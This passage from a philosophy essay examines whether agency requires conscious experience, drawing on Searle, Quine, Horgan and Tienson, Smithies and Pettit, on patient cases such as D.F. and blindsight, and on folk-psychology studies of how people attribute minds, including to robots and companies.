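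Searle supports this with an argument from the American philosopher W. V. Quine. Suppose a linguist is translating an unknown language and hears a speaker say "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. She writes down "rabbit", but the word could also mean "attached rabbit parts" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", since both are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. She could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but she would first have to translate "same", and by changing that translation she can make any answer fit any theory. Hossein Khani explains in *Quine and First-Person Authority* that, for Quine, no fact makes one translation the right one, because several are compatible with all the physical facts, including everything the speaker is disposed to say.

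Searle accepts this conclusion for zombies. He argues that if nothing determines which aspectual shape a zombie's state has, the state has none, and so it isn't about anything.

But Quine thought that the problem also arises within one's own language. Someone could translate English into the foreign language with one manual and back into English with another, and "rabbit" might come back as "rabbit stage". If Quine is right, nothing settles what conscious speakers of English mean either, and by Searle's reasoning their words and thoughts wouldn't be about anything.

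Searle had already rejected this result in his 1987 article *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person*. He argued that he knows from his own case that meaning a rabbit differs from meaning a stage of a rabbit, so any theory that denies this difference must be wrong. He blamed Quine's behaviourism for the mistake. Hossein Khani objects that Quine can't simply give up behaviourism about language, because it follows from his more general view that every fact depends on physical facts. That is a problem for Quine, but Searle doesn't have to share it. It seems more certain that we can think about rabbits than that any theory of meaning is true.

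Searle knows from his own case that his thoughts are about rabbits, but he doesn't know in the same way that consciousness makes them so. Kriegel asks what makes a conscious thought about rabbits and not about stages of rabbits. One possibility is some subtle natural relation between the thinker's brain and rabbits, but then an unconscious state could stand in the same relation, and it seems a zombie's state could too. The other possibility is something outside nature, which Searle can't accept because he regards consciousness as a biological phenomenon. He could say that experience is part of nature and determines by itself what a thought is about, a view philosophers call phenomenal intentionality. But he would need to explain how, and his argument for the Connection Principle contains no such explanation.

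The zombie could still want something even if Searle is right that nothing settles whether it wants water or H₂O. Similarly, a mountain can exist without there being a fact about exactly where it ends, and the sea still isn't part of it. If a zombie crossed a desert to reach a spring, dug when the spring was dry, and ignored the sand it threw aside, then it was looking for water and not for sand. Searle would need to show that the indeterminacy is so great that even sand remains a possibility. Quine's "Gavagai" example doesn't show this, because all the rival translations apply only where there is a rabbit.

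## Whether a being without experience could act for reasons

Searle never explained how experience could make a thought be about rabbits rather than stages of rabbits, but Terence Horgan and John Tienson have tried to. Other philosophers defend the phenomenal requirement by arguing that only conscious beings can have reasons, or that nobody can want anything without being able to feel.

### What thinking is like

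Horgan and Tienson (2002) argue against separatism, their name for the common philosophical view that experience and intentionality (being about something) are separate. On this view, pains aren't about anything and beliefs don't feel like anything. Horgan and Tienson reply that pain does represent something, because people feel it as being in a particular part of the body, and amputees may even feel it in a missing limb. They also argue that conscious thought has a feel, which varies with what the thought is about.

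Horgan and Tienson ask readers to read "Visiting relatives can be boring" first as a remark about relatives who come to stay, and then as a remark about going to see them. The words sound the same in your head, but they think the two readings feel different. They don't think the difference depends on words. Someone working in a garage while talking philosophy with a friend may reach for a tool that is out of sight, consciously thinking that it is in the cabinet, even though she is using words only for the conversation. They apply the same idea to Quine's puzzle. In their view, thinking that rabbits have tails feels different from thinking that collections of undetached rabbit parts have tail-subsets, so experience could settle which of these someone is thinking.

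They then argue that experience is enough by itself to determine much of what a person's thoughts are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) reconstructs the argument roughly as follows. Imagine that you and a being whose experiences match yours exactly throughout its existence, although it may be only a brain in a vat, both seem to see a crooked picture.

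1. You and your duplicate have perceptions with the same content. Each is accurate only if there is a picture in front of the perceiver and it is crooked.
2. You both accept what you seem to see, and accepting it feels the same to both of you. So you share beliefs about what you perceive.
3. You also share many thoughts that go beyond perception, such as the thought that there is beer in the fridge.
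4. Therefore any being with your experiences would share much of the content of your thoughts, whatever its surroundings were like.

Horgan and Tienson accept that surroundings matter in another way. If two people look at different barns and each thinks "That's an old barn", whether each thought is true depends on the age of the barn that person sees. But they argue that experience determines what sort of thing each thought could be about.

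Some philosophers don't find what Horgan and Tienson describe when they introspect. Wilson (2003), in *Intentionality and Phenomenology*, reports that when he thought that George Bush was President, he had images and sounds of a speech on television. After a short break he had the same thought again, with no distinctive experience. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, add that two people could picture the same plate of meatloaf while one thinks about tonight's dinner and the other thinks that soy loaf is a healthy alternative. Horgan and Tienson can answer that the feel of a thought isn't a mental image, but then their argument relies on a kind of experience that some careful people say they don't have, and it is hard to see how to settle who is right.

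Even if Horgan and Tienson are right about experience, their argument shows at most that experience is enough to give thoughts their content. It doesn't establish the phenomenal requirement, which is that experience is necessary. Bailey and Richards make this point with a zombie, a being that works and behaves just like a conscious person but has no experience. Horgan and Tienson's argument covers only beings that share your experiences. A zombie has none, so the argument doesn't rule out that its thoughts have the same content as yours.

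Horgan and Tienson could add that no thought has a given content without the matching experience. Bailey and Richards reply that experience and content would then always vary together, and that someone could just as well say that a thought's content explains how it feels. Horgan and Tienson would need a further argument that the experience explains the content.

Their view is a version of the phenomenal intentionality theory, which in its most common form holds that all intentional states either consist of experience or derive their intentionality at least partly from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this claim covers only actual states. A supporter can therefore allow that some merely possible being has thoughts without experience, much as Fodor allowed for angels who are rational by reflex. The phenomenal requirement concerns every possible agent, so it could be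 false even if the theory were true.

Some supporters go further and claim, as Searle does, that only experience can determine whether someone is thinking about rabbits or undetached rabbit parts, so a zombie's thoughts would have no definite content. But if experience determines this and the physical facts don't, experience must be something beyond the physical facts, which neither Searle nor anyone who thinks the mind is physical can accept.

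### Whether zombies can have reasons

In *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, Smithies (2012) accepts that a zombie could have states that represent the world, but he denies that these states would be beliefs.

1. Every belief gives its owner reasons to draw some conclusions and not others.
2. A state can do this only if it is conscious, or if its content can become the content of a conscious judgement.
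3. Nothing in a zombie meets this condition.
4. Therefore a zombie has no beliefs.

Smithies's conclusion is about belief and reasoning, but it also implies that zombies can't act for reasons, if acting for a reason means acting on a belief.

Premise 1 implies only that we can ask whether someone's reasoning is reasonable, not that people reason well. We can't sensibly ask this about every process that uses representations. The visual system derives the shape of a table from two flat images on the retinas, but it would be odd to call this process reasonable or unreasonable.

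Smithies then asks what explains this difference between beliefs and the states of the visual system. The philosopher Stephen Stich had suggested that beliefs combine freely with one another in inference, while the states of specialised systems stay isolated. Suppose your brain's language system uses a rule of grammar that you aren't aware of, and you believe that if people use this rule, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. You won't conclude that he is mistaken, because the stored rule never combines with your belief.

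Smithies changes the example in two ways to separate consciousness from integration. In the first version, you are disposed to judge consciously that people use the rule, but not to draw the conclusion about Chomsky. Smithies thinks you ought to draw it, so your state is a belief even though it is isolated. In the second version, you are disposed to draw the conclusion but not to judge that people use the rule. Smithies thinks you then have no good reason for the conclusion, so your state isn't a belief even though it is integrated. He concludes that access to consciousness makes the difference. He connects this with critical reflection because, in his view, a belief is rational if it would survive ideal reflection, and people can reflect only on what introspection reveals to them.

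However, the second version of the example removes more than experience. Someone who isn't disposed to judge that people use the rule presumably can't state it, test it against examples or give it up when someone refutes it. Losing these abilities could explain why she has no reason to draw the conclusion. A zombie would keep them all. It would mention the rule if asked why Chomsky was mistaken, and it would take the claim back if given a counterexample. To show that experience matters, Smithies needs a case in which only experience is missing. The zombie is that case, but whether a zombie has reasons is the question in dispute. Smithies regards the connection between consciousness and rationality as fundamental, so he has no deeper explanation to support his view.

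Raleigh raises a related problem in *Book Symposium*, a discussion of Smithies's later book. Smithies accepts unconscious representations because our best scientific theories rely on them, and Raleigh asks whether the same reasoning would support calling zombies rational. If a zombie doctor changed her diagnosis after reading a blood test, it would be hard to explain the change without saying that she took the result as evidence. Raleigh also asks how experience can help explain what a person believes if her zombie twin has states with all the same causes and effects.

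David Chalmers suggested that we could define "pseudobelief" as belief without any connection to consciousness, and that it could explain most of what belief explains. Smithies agrees that it matters little which of the two we call belief, and claims only that one of them has a special role in reasoning. But the functional account of agency requires representations that guide behaviour, and Smithies grants that zombies could have these. The standard theory of action requires beliefs and desires, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a theory about functional organisation, since what matters is that the right states cause the right movements in the right way. If pseudobeliefs can play that causal role, a zombie could be an agent even if Smithies is right that it has no beliefs in his sense.

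### Wanting without feeling

An agent also needs goals. On the hedonic theory of desire, wanting something means being disposed to take pleasure in it, so a being that can't feel pleasure has no goals.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, repeats a common objection to pleasure-based theories of desire. Satisfying a desire causes pleasure, and causes are distinct from their effects, so pleasure is distinct from desire. This objection works against the view that a desire *is* a feeling of pleasure, but not against the view that it is a disposition to have one. We define a glass's fragility by what would make it break, even though being fragile is distinct from breaking.

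Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's better objection is that someone could act from duty without any pleasure. Suppose a man has promised to visit an uncle he dislikes. When his train is cancelled, he finds a bus. He doesn't expect to enjoy the visit, and he won't enjoy having made it. His search for a bus is enough evidence that he wants to keep his promise. We don't need to know whether, as a hedonic theorist might say, he will feel some satisfaction at having kept it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also quote Timothy Schroeder's description of the standard theory, according to which a desire depends on what motivates someone and can motivate them whether or not it is conscious.

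The hedonic theory may be right that a being gains nothing by getting what it pursues if nothing ever feels good or bad to it. But a being can have a goal without benefiting from reaching it, as people do when they pursue things that do them no good.

However, the man in this example can feel pleasure at other times, so the example shows only that a particular desire doesn't need its own pleasure. It doesn't show that a being with no feelings could have desires. Evidence about unconscious action has a similar limit.

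### Posting a card through an unseen slot

In 1988 carbon monoxide poisoning damaged the brain of a 34-year-old woman known to researchers as D.F. She could still see colours and textures, but she could no longer recognise shapes or tell which way a line sloped. In 1991 Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues tested her with a slot they could turn to different angles. She did little better than chance when they asked her to hold a card at the same angle as the slot, but when they asked her to post the card through it, she turned the card to the right angle as she reached out, and did almost as well as people with normal sight.

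D.F. showed the same pattern with blocks that had the same area but different widths. She opened her finger and thumb further when reaching for a wider block, but when asked to show a block's width with her finger and thumb without reaching for it, she couldn't. In a later experiment, when she had to wait two seconds after the block disappeared from view before showing how she would pick it up, her grip no longer matched the block's width.

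Milner and Goodale explained these results by distinguishing two streams of visual processing. One supports conscious recognition of objects, and the other controls movements without giving rise to experience. Smithies relies on this distinction to argue that unconscious states can represent things. He also mentions the Titchener illusion, in which surrounding circles make a disc look larger or smaller than it is. People misjudge the size of the disc but reportedly still open their hands by the right amount to pick it up. Karl Kopiske and colleagues weakened that evidence in 2016, when they tested 144 people in four laboratories and found that the illusion affects grasping too.

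The results from D.F. have also been challenged. In 2012 Thomas Schenk had her reach for objects she saw in a mirror, so her hand closed on empty space. Her grip no longer matched their widths, which suggested that she had been relying on touch. Milner, Goodale and colleagues then found that her grip did match the widths she saw as long as her fingers closed on a real object, even if that object was always the same size. Touch therefore seems to matter, but she can't have used it to learn how wide each new object was.

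Another patient, T.N., was a doctor who lost the primary visual cortex on both sides of his brain after two strokes. He was blind by ordinary tests and normally walked with a cane. In 2008, Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported that he walked down a corridor without the cane and avoided all the boxes and other objects they had put in his way. He had no idea the objects were there. Researchers call such abilities blindsight.

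Ian Phillips has argued that people with blindsight may have faint or degraded conscious visual experiences which they are reluctant to report as seeing. This is hard to rule out because researchers have to rely partly on what patients say about their own experience. His argument is weaker for T.N. than for patients with some remaining visual cortex, but one walk by one patient is not enough evidence to decide the question.

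### Wu and his critics on zombie agency

Philosophers have asked whether results like these show that people sometimes act as zombies would, guided by vision that they don't experience. Christopher Mole argued in 2009 that neither D.F.'s case nor the illusion experiments show this. A gesture can express part of what someone experiences. Someone who sees a fish as "this big" may hold her hands apart to show its size, even if she couldn't give it in centimetres. D.F. might likewise experience the slot as sloping "like this" when she turns the card to post it.

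Mole's suggestion shows that a person's failure to describe something doesn't prove that they don't experience it. But it seems harder to apply to the matching task, in which the researchers asked D.F. to show the angle with a card in her hand. That is the sort of gesture Mole has in mind, and she couldn't do it.

Wayne Wu replied to Mole in *The Case for Zombie Agency* (2013). He argued that people are zombie agents at least to some extent, but that the evidence supports only minimal zombie agency. An experiment that Goodale, Denis Pélisson and Claude Prablanc published in 1986 may show what a minimal case looks like. People pointed at a light, which sometimes jumped while their eyes were moving towards it. They didn't notice the jump, but their hands changed course and reached the new position. The change of course was unconscious, but it was a small part of something they were consciously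 trying to do.

Joshua Shepherd has objected to stronger claims about zombie action, arguing that conscious vision helps control some kinds of action. Wu can accept this, because someone threading a needle may need to see the thread consciously even if she doesn't consciously see everything that guides her fingers.

These cases don't show that a being that was never conscious could act. D.F. was conscious of the researchers' instructions and of the card in her hand, and she wanted to post it. T.N. was awake and meant to walk down the corridor. Each apparently lacked conscious sight of something that guided their movements. Their cases count against the view that people must experience everything that guides their actions, but Searle, whose driver changes gear without noticing, didn't hold that view. A defender of the phenomenal requirement can say that D.F.'s unconscious vision helped to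 produce an action only because it served a goal she was conscious of.

Insects might provide a better test. Smithies mentions honey bees and desert ants, whose perceptual systems must explain complex behaviour, and says it is an open question whether these insects are conscious. Suppose scientists established that a desert ant has no experience. Its journey back to the nest would then not depend on any present or past conscious goal. Followers of Searle would probably say the ant only behaved as if it wanted to get home, but they could no longer say it borrowed its goal from a conscious state.

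### Sleepwalkers

Sleepwalking might seem to be a case of longer and more complicated action without experience. One night in 1987 Kenneth Parks, a 23-year-old Canadian, got up, drove about 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home, attacked them both, and killed his mother-in-law. He had been on good terms with them. Experts testified that he had been sleepwalking, the jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal in 1992.

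To drive that far, Parks had to follow the road and respond to what was on it. If he experienced nothing, a person can do this without consciousness. But his defence was that he had not acted voluntarily, so anyone who accepts the verdict has some reason to deny that he was acting at all. The philosopher Neil Levy thinks people in such states carry out familiar routines but can't assess what they are doing in light of everything they know and care about. If so, sleepwalkers may meet Pettit's tests only in part, because they adjust their movements to the road but miss things that would make them stop if they were awake.

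It is also uncertain whether sleepwalkers lack experience. In a 2009 study by Delphine Oudiette and colleagues, about seven in ten adult patients remembered something dreamlike from at least one episode of sleepwalking or sleep terror. The others may have had experiences and forgotten them. And Parks, like D.F. and T.N., was conscious for most of his life, so even if he had no experience during his episode, he is not an example of a being that has never been conscious.

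### Building a moral agent without consciousness

Levy concludes more generally that responsibility depends on access consciousness and not on experience. In Block's terms, a state is access conscious when a person can use it in reasoning. In *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, Madva (2019) disputes Levy's conclusion on ethical, epistemic and neuroscientific grounds.

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Kenneth Himma takes the opposite view to Levy's. He uses "moral agent" to mean an agent that is accountable for what it does. Dogs are agents but not moral agents. A moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and must know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong involves having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly. Himma thinks it reasonable to suppose that all these capacities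 presuppose consciousness. He adds that it makes sense to praise or punish only beings that can feel emotions such as pride and shame.

Semler argues that the capacities needed for moral agency don't presuppose experience. She imagines a team of computer scientists and philosophers who want to build a robot that is a moral agent and can give it any sophisticated capacity except experience. She goes through four capacities the robot would need and asks whether any of them depends on experience.

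The robot must first be able to act intentionally. Semler argues that beliefs, desires and intentions don't need to feel like anything. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and she relies on this when she takes her passport to Zurich, but believing it doesn't feel like anything to her. Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any craving for one.

This is the weakest part of Semler's case against the phenomenal requirement. Searle and Smithies already accept unconscious beliefs that have the right connection with consciousness, and Kaitlyn could consciously think about Switzerland at any time. Semler also points out that leading theories of belief don't mention experience, but Searle and Smithies think those theories leave something out.

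The robot must also have moral concepts. Pain is the hardest of these for Semler's account, since the robot will never know what pain feels like. She argues that the robot could still know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. We also use this sort of knowledge when we think about someone else's pain. She compares the robot to a person who has never touched sandpaper but knows that it is rough.

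Raffaele Rodogno objects that nobody can fully grasp moral wrongness without moral emotions. He imagines a blind woman with a device that tells her the light frequencies of whatever she touches. She could draw most of the inferences about colour that sighted people draw, but he thinks she would miss some, such as those that connect colours with calmness or tiredness. Semler answers that she could learn that blue makes people calm, and that it would be too strict to say she lacks the concept of red just because she can't draw a few inferences. This seems right, because it would be very odd to tell a blind art historian that she doesn't know what "red" means.

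The third capacity is responding to moral reasons. Suppose Aleks can take a short path home, on which he would injure a bystander, or a longer one, on which he wouldn't. He has to notice that someone would be hurt, treat this as a reason against the short path, and be able to change his route because of it. Semler thinks a robot could do all of this. Carissa Véliz objects that a moral agent must feel the pull of moral reasons. Semler replies that people sometimes decide correctly when they feel no pull, or when their feelings favour the wrong choice. Like the case of the man who visits his uncle, this shows that feeling isn't needed on every occasion, but not that someone who had never felt any pull could have learned to recognise moral reasons.

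Finally, the robot has to understand morality and not just follow a rulebook. According to a list of abilities that Semler borrows from Alison Hills, someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case. None of these abilities obviously involves experience. People also don't need to share an experience to see why it matters morally. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand why it matters that another person is one, and we can understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without knowing what its suffering is like.

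Véliz has a good answer to this. The people in these examples all know what *some* pain is like, and perhaps this small amount of experience helps them understand the rest. Semler accepts that nothing in existence has moral understanding without consciousness, and that her claim is speculative to that extent. But she asks why knowing what a stubbed toe feels like should help anyone understand betrayal or political oppression, and why knowing that these things are bad for people isn't enough. These are fair questions, but they move the burden of proof to the other side without showing that the robot is possible.

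Himma's point about praise and punishment needs a separate reply. Semler admits that some of our practices would make no sense for the robot, such as praising it to make it happy. But she thinks it could still deserve praise, since it helped a stranger because helping was right. Much depends on what responsibility is, and Semler expects to leave unconvinced those whose theories of it give a central place to emotions such as guilt and resentment. A zombie that had hurt someone could explain why this was wrong and offer compensation, but it couldn't feel the remorse that many victims want from an offender.

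Semler mainly opposes philosophers who argue that AI systems could not be moral agents because they lack consciousness. If she is right, they need another argument. She doesn't conclude that any existing system is a moral agent, and she says that simple chatbots are not. A language agent that plans parties may act on its goals without being able to recognise a moral reason.

Every moral agent is an agent, so a moral agent without experience would refute the claim that agency requires experience. But if Semler is wrong and Himma is right, that claim still wouldn't follow, because responsibility might require experience even if agency doesn't.

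### Beings that experience but never act

Galen Strawson imagined beings that have experiences but cannot act. His Weather Watchers, whom Smithies discusses, are intelligent creatures rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, emotions, beliefs and desires, but their bodies make any behaviour impossible, and they aren't even disposed to behave. A Weather Watcher might hope for rain all morning and be disappointed when the clouds pass, without showing either feeling.

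If beliefs are by definition dispositions to behave, this story makes no sense. Smithies thinks it does make sense, because he defines beliefs by the conscious judgements they would cause. Many people will probably find at least part of it plausible. Someone who became completely paralysed would still believe that it was raining, although she could once act and might still be disposed to act if her body allowed it.

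On the functional account, the Weather Watchers are not agents, since nothing they want affects what happens around them. But if they can act in their minds, for instance by deciding to work out whether it will rain tomorrow, they are agents of a limited kind. If their thoughts simply come to them, they have experience without agency. In that case experience isn't enough to make something an agent, though it could still be necessary.

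## The objection from how we recognise agents

Pettit's main objection to requiring either classical computation or conscious experience for agency relies on how we recognise agents. We treat one another and many animals as agents because of how they behave, without any view about the processing inside them. Suppose a dog's owner hides its ball behind the sofa, and the dog noses under the cushions, then goes round the back. The owner concludes that the dog wants the ball and thinks the ball is somewhere near the sofa, although she has no idea how its brain stores this information. Pettit concludes that our concept of an agent doesn't include any view about inner processing.

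This objection works better against the architectural requirement than against the phenomenal one. The owner has no view about symbols, but she almost certainly thinks her dog can feel hunger and pain. We believe that most of the things we confidently treat as agents are also conscious, so we rarely have to ask whether agency could exist without consciousness. A follower of Searle could say that we assume consciousness whenever we recognise an agent, and don't notice the assumption because we seldom have reason to doubt it.

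### Filling the roles of belief and desire

Frank Jackson and Pettit had already given a fuller version of the argument in *In defence of folk psychology* (1990). Folk psychology is the philosophers' name for our everyday way of explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires. The paper defends it against eliminativists, who think that beliefs and desires may not exist. Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument about neural networks is one way to reach that conclusion.

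In everyday explanation, we infer people's beliefs and desires from their situations and behaviour, then use those beliefs and desires to predict what they will do. When Nina looks out at the rain and picks up an umbrella, we infer that she believes it is raining and wants to stay dry. We then predict that she will go back for the umbrella if she leaves it on the bus. Everyday explanation thus gives each belief and desire a functional role. The argument is roughly as follows.

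1. Having a state that fills the role of a belief or desire is sufficient for having that belief or desire.
2. People have states that fill these roles.
3. Therefore people have beliefs and desires.

Eliminativists say that folk psychology is a theory, and so could turn out to be badly wrong. Jackson and Pettit agree, and add that it is wrong about many objects, such as the Taj Mahal, which has no beliefs. But they think the evidence that people satisfy the theory is unusually strong, because the theory is only about roles. We can learn little from Nina's behaviour about whether her brain contains sentences, but much more about whether something in her responds to rain and helps to send her back for the umbrella. This evidence isn't conclusive, since Blockhead, which runs on a lookup table, would behave in the same way without such states, but nobody seriously suspects that Nina works like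 that.

Premise 1 is the one that conflicts with the two extra requirements. If filling the roles is sufficient, a thing can have beliefs and desires whatever its architecture and whether or not it feels anything. Jackson and Pettit remark that felt qualities are not essential to belief or desire. If that is right, their account avoids a familiar objection to functionalism, that a state could play the role of pain without hurting. But the remark doesn't count against Searle and Smithies, who accept unfelt beliefs and require only that such beliefs be connected to consciousness in the right way.

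Critics can also argue that our everyday concept may include a view about inner processing. Stich and Ravenscroft (1993), in *What is Folk Psychology?*, point out that ordinary people don't think they are using a theory when they explain what someone did. But cognitive scientists often explain an ability by principles that people use but can't state, such as the rules of grammar. If folk psychology is a theory made up of such principles, the dog's owner could have a view about inner processing without knowing it.

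A story by Wilfrid Sellars suggests what that view might be. In it, a genius called Jones wonders why people behave intelligently even when they aren't talking, and supposes that they have inner episodes, which he models on speech. If our hidden theory resembled Jones's, we would already think of thoughts as something like sentences. But we can't be strongly committed to this, because we attribute beliefs to dogs without wondering whether they have anything like inner speech.

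Stich and Ravenscroft add that, in some senses of the term, folk psychology contains no claims at all. It might, for instance, be only a skill. In that case it includes no view about inner processing, as Pettit says, but it doesn't support premise 1 either. Someone good at catching balls can predict where a ball will land, but her skill doesn't define gravity.

### Gold and its atoms

Someone could accept what Pettit says about our concept of agency and still reject his conclusion. For thousands of years, people recognised gold by its colour, weight and resistance to tarnish, without knowing about protons. But gold is the element whose atoms have 79 protons, so a mineral with a different composition isn't gold, even if it looks like it. Behaviour might likewise be how we recognise agents, while something inside them makes them agents.

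Jackson and Pettit consider a version of their view that leaves room for this. On this version, the everyday roles only fix which inner organisation the word "belief" refers to, much as colour and weight once helped to fix which metal "gold" referred to. They don't define belief. This could bring back the architectural requirement, as could the earlier comparison of belief with water. If the organisation that fills the role in human beings turned out to be a classical system of inner sentences, only things with such a system would have beliefs to act on, so only they could be agents.

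This version still lets Jackson and Pettit defend human beliefs against eliminativists, since people have whatever fills the roles in people. But it doesn't require them to claim that any being with states that fill the roles has beliefs, and an argument against the two requirements needs that stronger claim. Searle could use the same method and say that "wanting" refers to the kind of state we are in when we are thirsty, which is either conscious or able to become conscious.

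But our use of the word "belief" suggests that it refers to a role, not to the mechanism that fills that role in us. Pieces of gold all have the same kind of atom, but we attribute beliefs and desires to people, dogs and perhaps octopuses, whose brains are very different. Anything these brains have in common is probably quite abstract, and so more like a role than a particular mechanism. Suppose scientists found that half of humanity thinks in sentences and the other half in maps. We would probably say that there are two ways of having beliefs, not that half of us have never believed anything. Similarly, when people discovered that jade is two different minerals, they went on calling both jade.

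A defender of the requirement could answer that usage sometimes changes to fit the science, as it did when people stopped calling whales fish. But she would still have to explain why "belief" refers to one level of organisation and not another. A human brain is a mass of living cells, a network and perhaps a classical computer, and whatever fills the role of belief could fit all three descriptions. If "belief" referred to the cells, no robot could have beliefs, even one that ran on classical symbols. If it referred to something more general, such as information that guides many different actions, a creature that used maps could have beliefs. We couldn't settle which level the word refers to by discovering that people think in inner sentences.

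### A film of two triangles and a disc

People also describe things as agents when they plainly aren't. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a side that opens like a door. The shapes were pieces of cardboard that Heider and Simmel moved slightly between photographs.

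Heider and Simmel asked 34 women to watch the film and write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The others described living things, usually people, although two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In one, two men fight over a woman, who slips into a room to get out of the way. Heider and Simmel told another 36 women to treat the shapes as people, and 35 described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar. When a third group of 44 watched the film backwards, all but two still saw human actions, although their stories varied more.

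The effect seems robust. Marañes, Gutierrez and Serrano (2024), in *Revisiting the Heider and Simmel experiment for social meaning attribution in virtual reality*, showed a recreated version of the animation on ordinary screens and in headsets, and the main findings held in both. They then encouraged everyone to imagine the shapes as people and showed it again. After this second viewing, viewers with headsets used more emotional language than viewers with screens.

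Pettit can explain why the triangles aren't agents, even though their behaviour looks like an agent's. The film shows a single sequence of movements, and nothing about the shapes determines what they would do if the situation changed. If someone had drawn a wall across the large triangle's path, it would have gone straight through. A viewer who really took it for an agent would be wrong about its dispositions, and we could correct her without mentioning symbols or consciousness. We might add that the purposes behind the movements belonged to the people who moved the cardboard.

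The viewers may not have been making a mistake, since people who describe a cartoon don't usually think the drawings have desires. Heider and Simmel used a few words like "fight" and "chase" in their own description of the film, because a purely geometrical one would have been too complicated. They also said they weren't testing whether viewers' responses were correct. Theriault and Young (2014) make a similar point about clocks and cars. We can say a car has a mind of its own while thinking that real mental states need something like a brain.

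This makes Pettit's premise harder to use. If people sometimes talk about cars and triangles as agents without meaning it, he can rely only on what they would still say after thinking about it, and some might then say that a real agent must be able to feel.

### How people group mental abilities

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, looked for a pattern in people's judgements about minds. They used 2,399 completed online surveys about thirteen characters, including a baby, a frog, a dog, a dead woman, a robot called Kismet, and God. Eighteen of the survey versions each covered one mental ability, such as feeling pain or making plans. In the pain survey, for example, people compared the characters two at a time and said which was more capable of feeling pain.

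The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions that underlie many ratings. They found two, which they called Experience and Agency. Experience included hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, while Agency included self-control, memory, planning and thought. God scored high on Agency and low on Experience. Judgements about who deserved punishment correlated mainly with Agency, and reluctance to harm a character correlated mainly with Experience.

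This seems to support Pettit, because respondents could apparently conceive of a God who plans a great deal but feels very little. But most of the abilities that define Experience are bodily sensations and emotions, and a being could lack hunger and fear and still be conscious. The survey also asked about consciousness, which it defined as "having experiences and being aware of things". It was related almost equally to both dimensions, with a loading of 0.71 on Experience and 0.69 on Agency. (A loading measures how closely an ability goes with a dimension, and 1 would be a perfect match.) *The Minds of God(s) and Humans* lists consciousness among the abilities that North Americans attribute to God, though it warns that this picture of God may be much less common elsewhere. So the respondents may have been thinking of an agent that lacks a body rather than experience.

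The study also produced mixed results about goals. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) describes "desire" as longing or hoping for things, and "planning" as making plans and working toward a goal. Desire belonged mainly with Experience, and planning mainly with Agency. A defender of the phenomenal requirement could cite the first result and a functionalist the second. The functional account needs only the second, since the bottle robot can work toward a goal without longing for anything.

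Later researchers have disagreed about the number of dimensions. In the original study, the first accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings and the second for 8%, so characters that ranked high on one ability tended to rank high on most others. *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, from 2022, argues that there is only one dimension. In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) asked each person about many abilities of a single thing, such as a beetle or a robot, and found three dimensions, which they called body, heart and mind. Body included hunger and pain, heart included pride and embarrassment, and mind included seeing, remembering and choosing.

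Two recent studies of robots reused all or nearly all of the original list of abilities. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (2023) again found two dimensions, but morality moved to Experience, and consciousness was slightly more closely associated with Agency. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (2024) found three dimensions in its first experiment, and got the original two only by setting the analysis to look for two.

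In most of these studies, hunger and pain fall into a different group from remembering and planning. But consciousness in general, which the phenomenal requirement is about, doesn't clearly belong to either group.

### A company that intends but doesn't hurt

Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz tried to test this more directly in 2008. They asked people how natural it sounds to attribute various mental states to a company, on a scale from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Sentences such as "Acme Corp. intends to release a new product this January" averaged between 5.2 and 6.6. Sentences about states that philosophers usually consider conscious, such as feeling excruciating pain, averaged between 2.1 and 4.7. In another experiment, people gave 5.3 to "Acme Corp. is upset about the court's recent ruling", but only 1.9 to "Acme Corp. is feeling upset". Knobe and Prinz concluded that people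 distinguish mental states that involve experience from those that don't, and attribute only those without experience to companies.

In *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, Sytsma and Machery repeated the first experiment and got a similar result, but they explain it differently. A company can't smile, cry or lie awake at night, so people may reject "Acme is in pain" because a company can't do what people in pain do, rather than because they think it has no experience. People also rated "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" at only 1.2, even though that sentence isn't about experience.

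Sytsma and Machery also noticed that the sentences in the second experiment differed in two ways, because only the one without "feeling" said what Acme was upset about. When they moved "about the court's recent ruling" to the other sentence, "is feeling upset" scored 3.9 and "is upset" scored 3.0. This reversed the original order, although the difference was just short of statistical significance. In *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, Reuter describes a more careful experiment in which Adam Arico varied the two separately. Adding "feeling" made no difference, but saying what the company was upset about made a large one.

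The first result has held up, but the result about the word "feeling" has not. Reuter reports that Bryce Huebner and colleagues also repeated the first result, although they found differences between cultures. People find it natural to say that a company believes and intends things, and strange to say that it is in pain. But when they say that a company believes something, they might not mean it literally, any more than they do when they say that a lawn is thirsty. They might also mean the people who work there. In a 2013 study by Mark Phelan, Arico and Shaun Nichols, people tended to choose "they" over "it" when they replaced a group's name in sentences about its mental states. Whether a company could be an agent in its own right is a separate question from how people talk about it.

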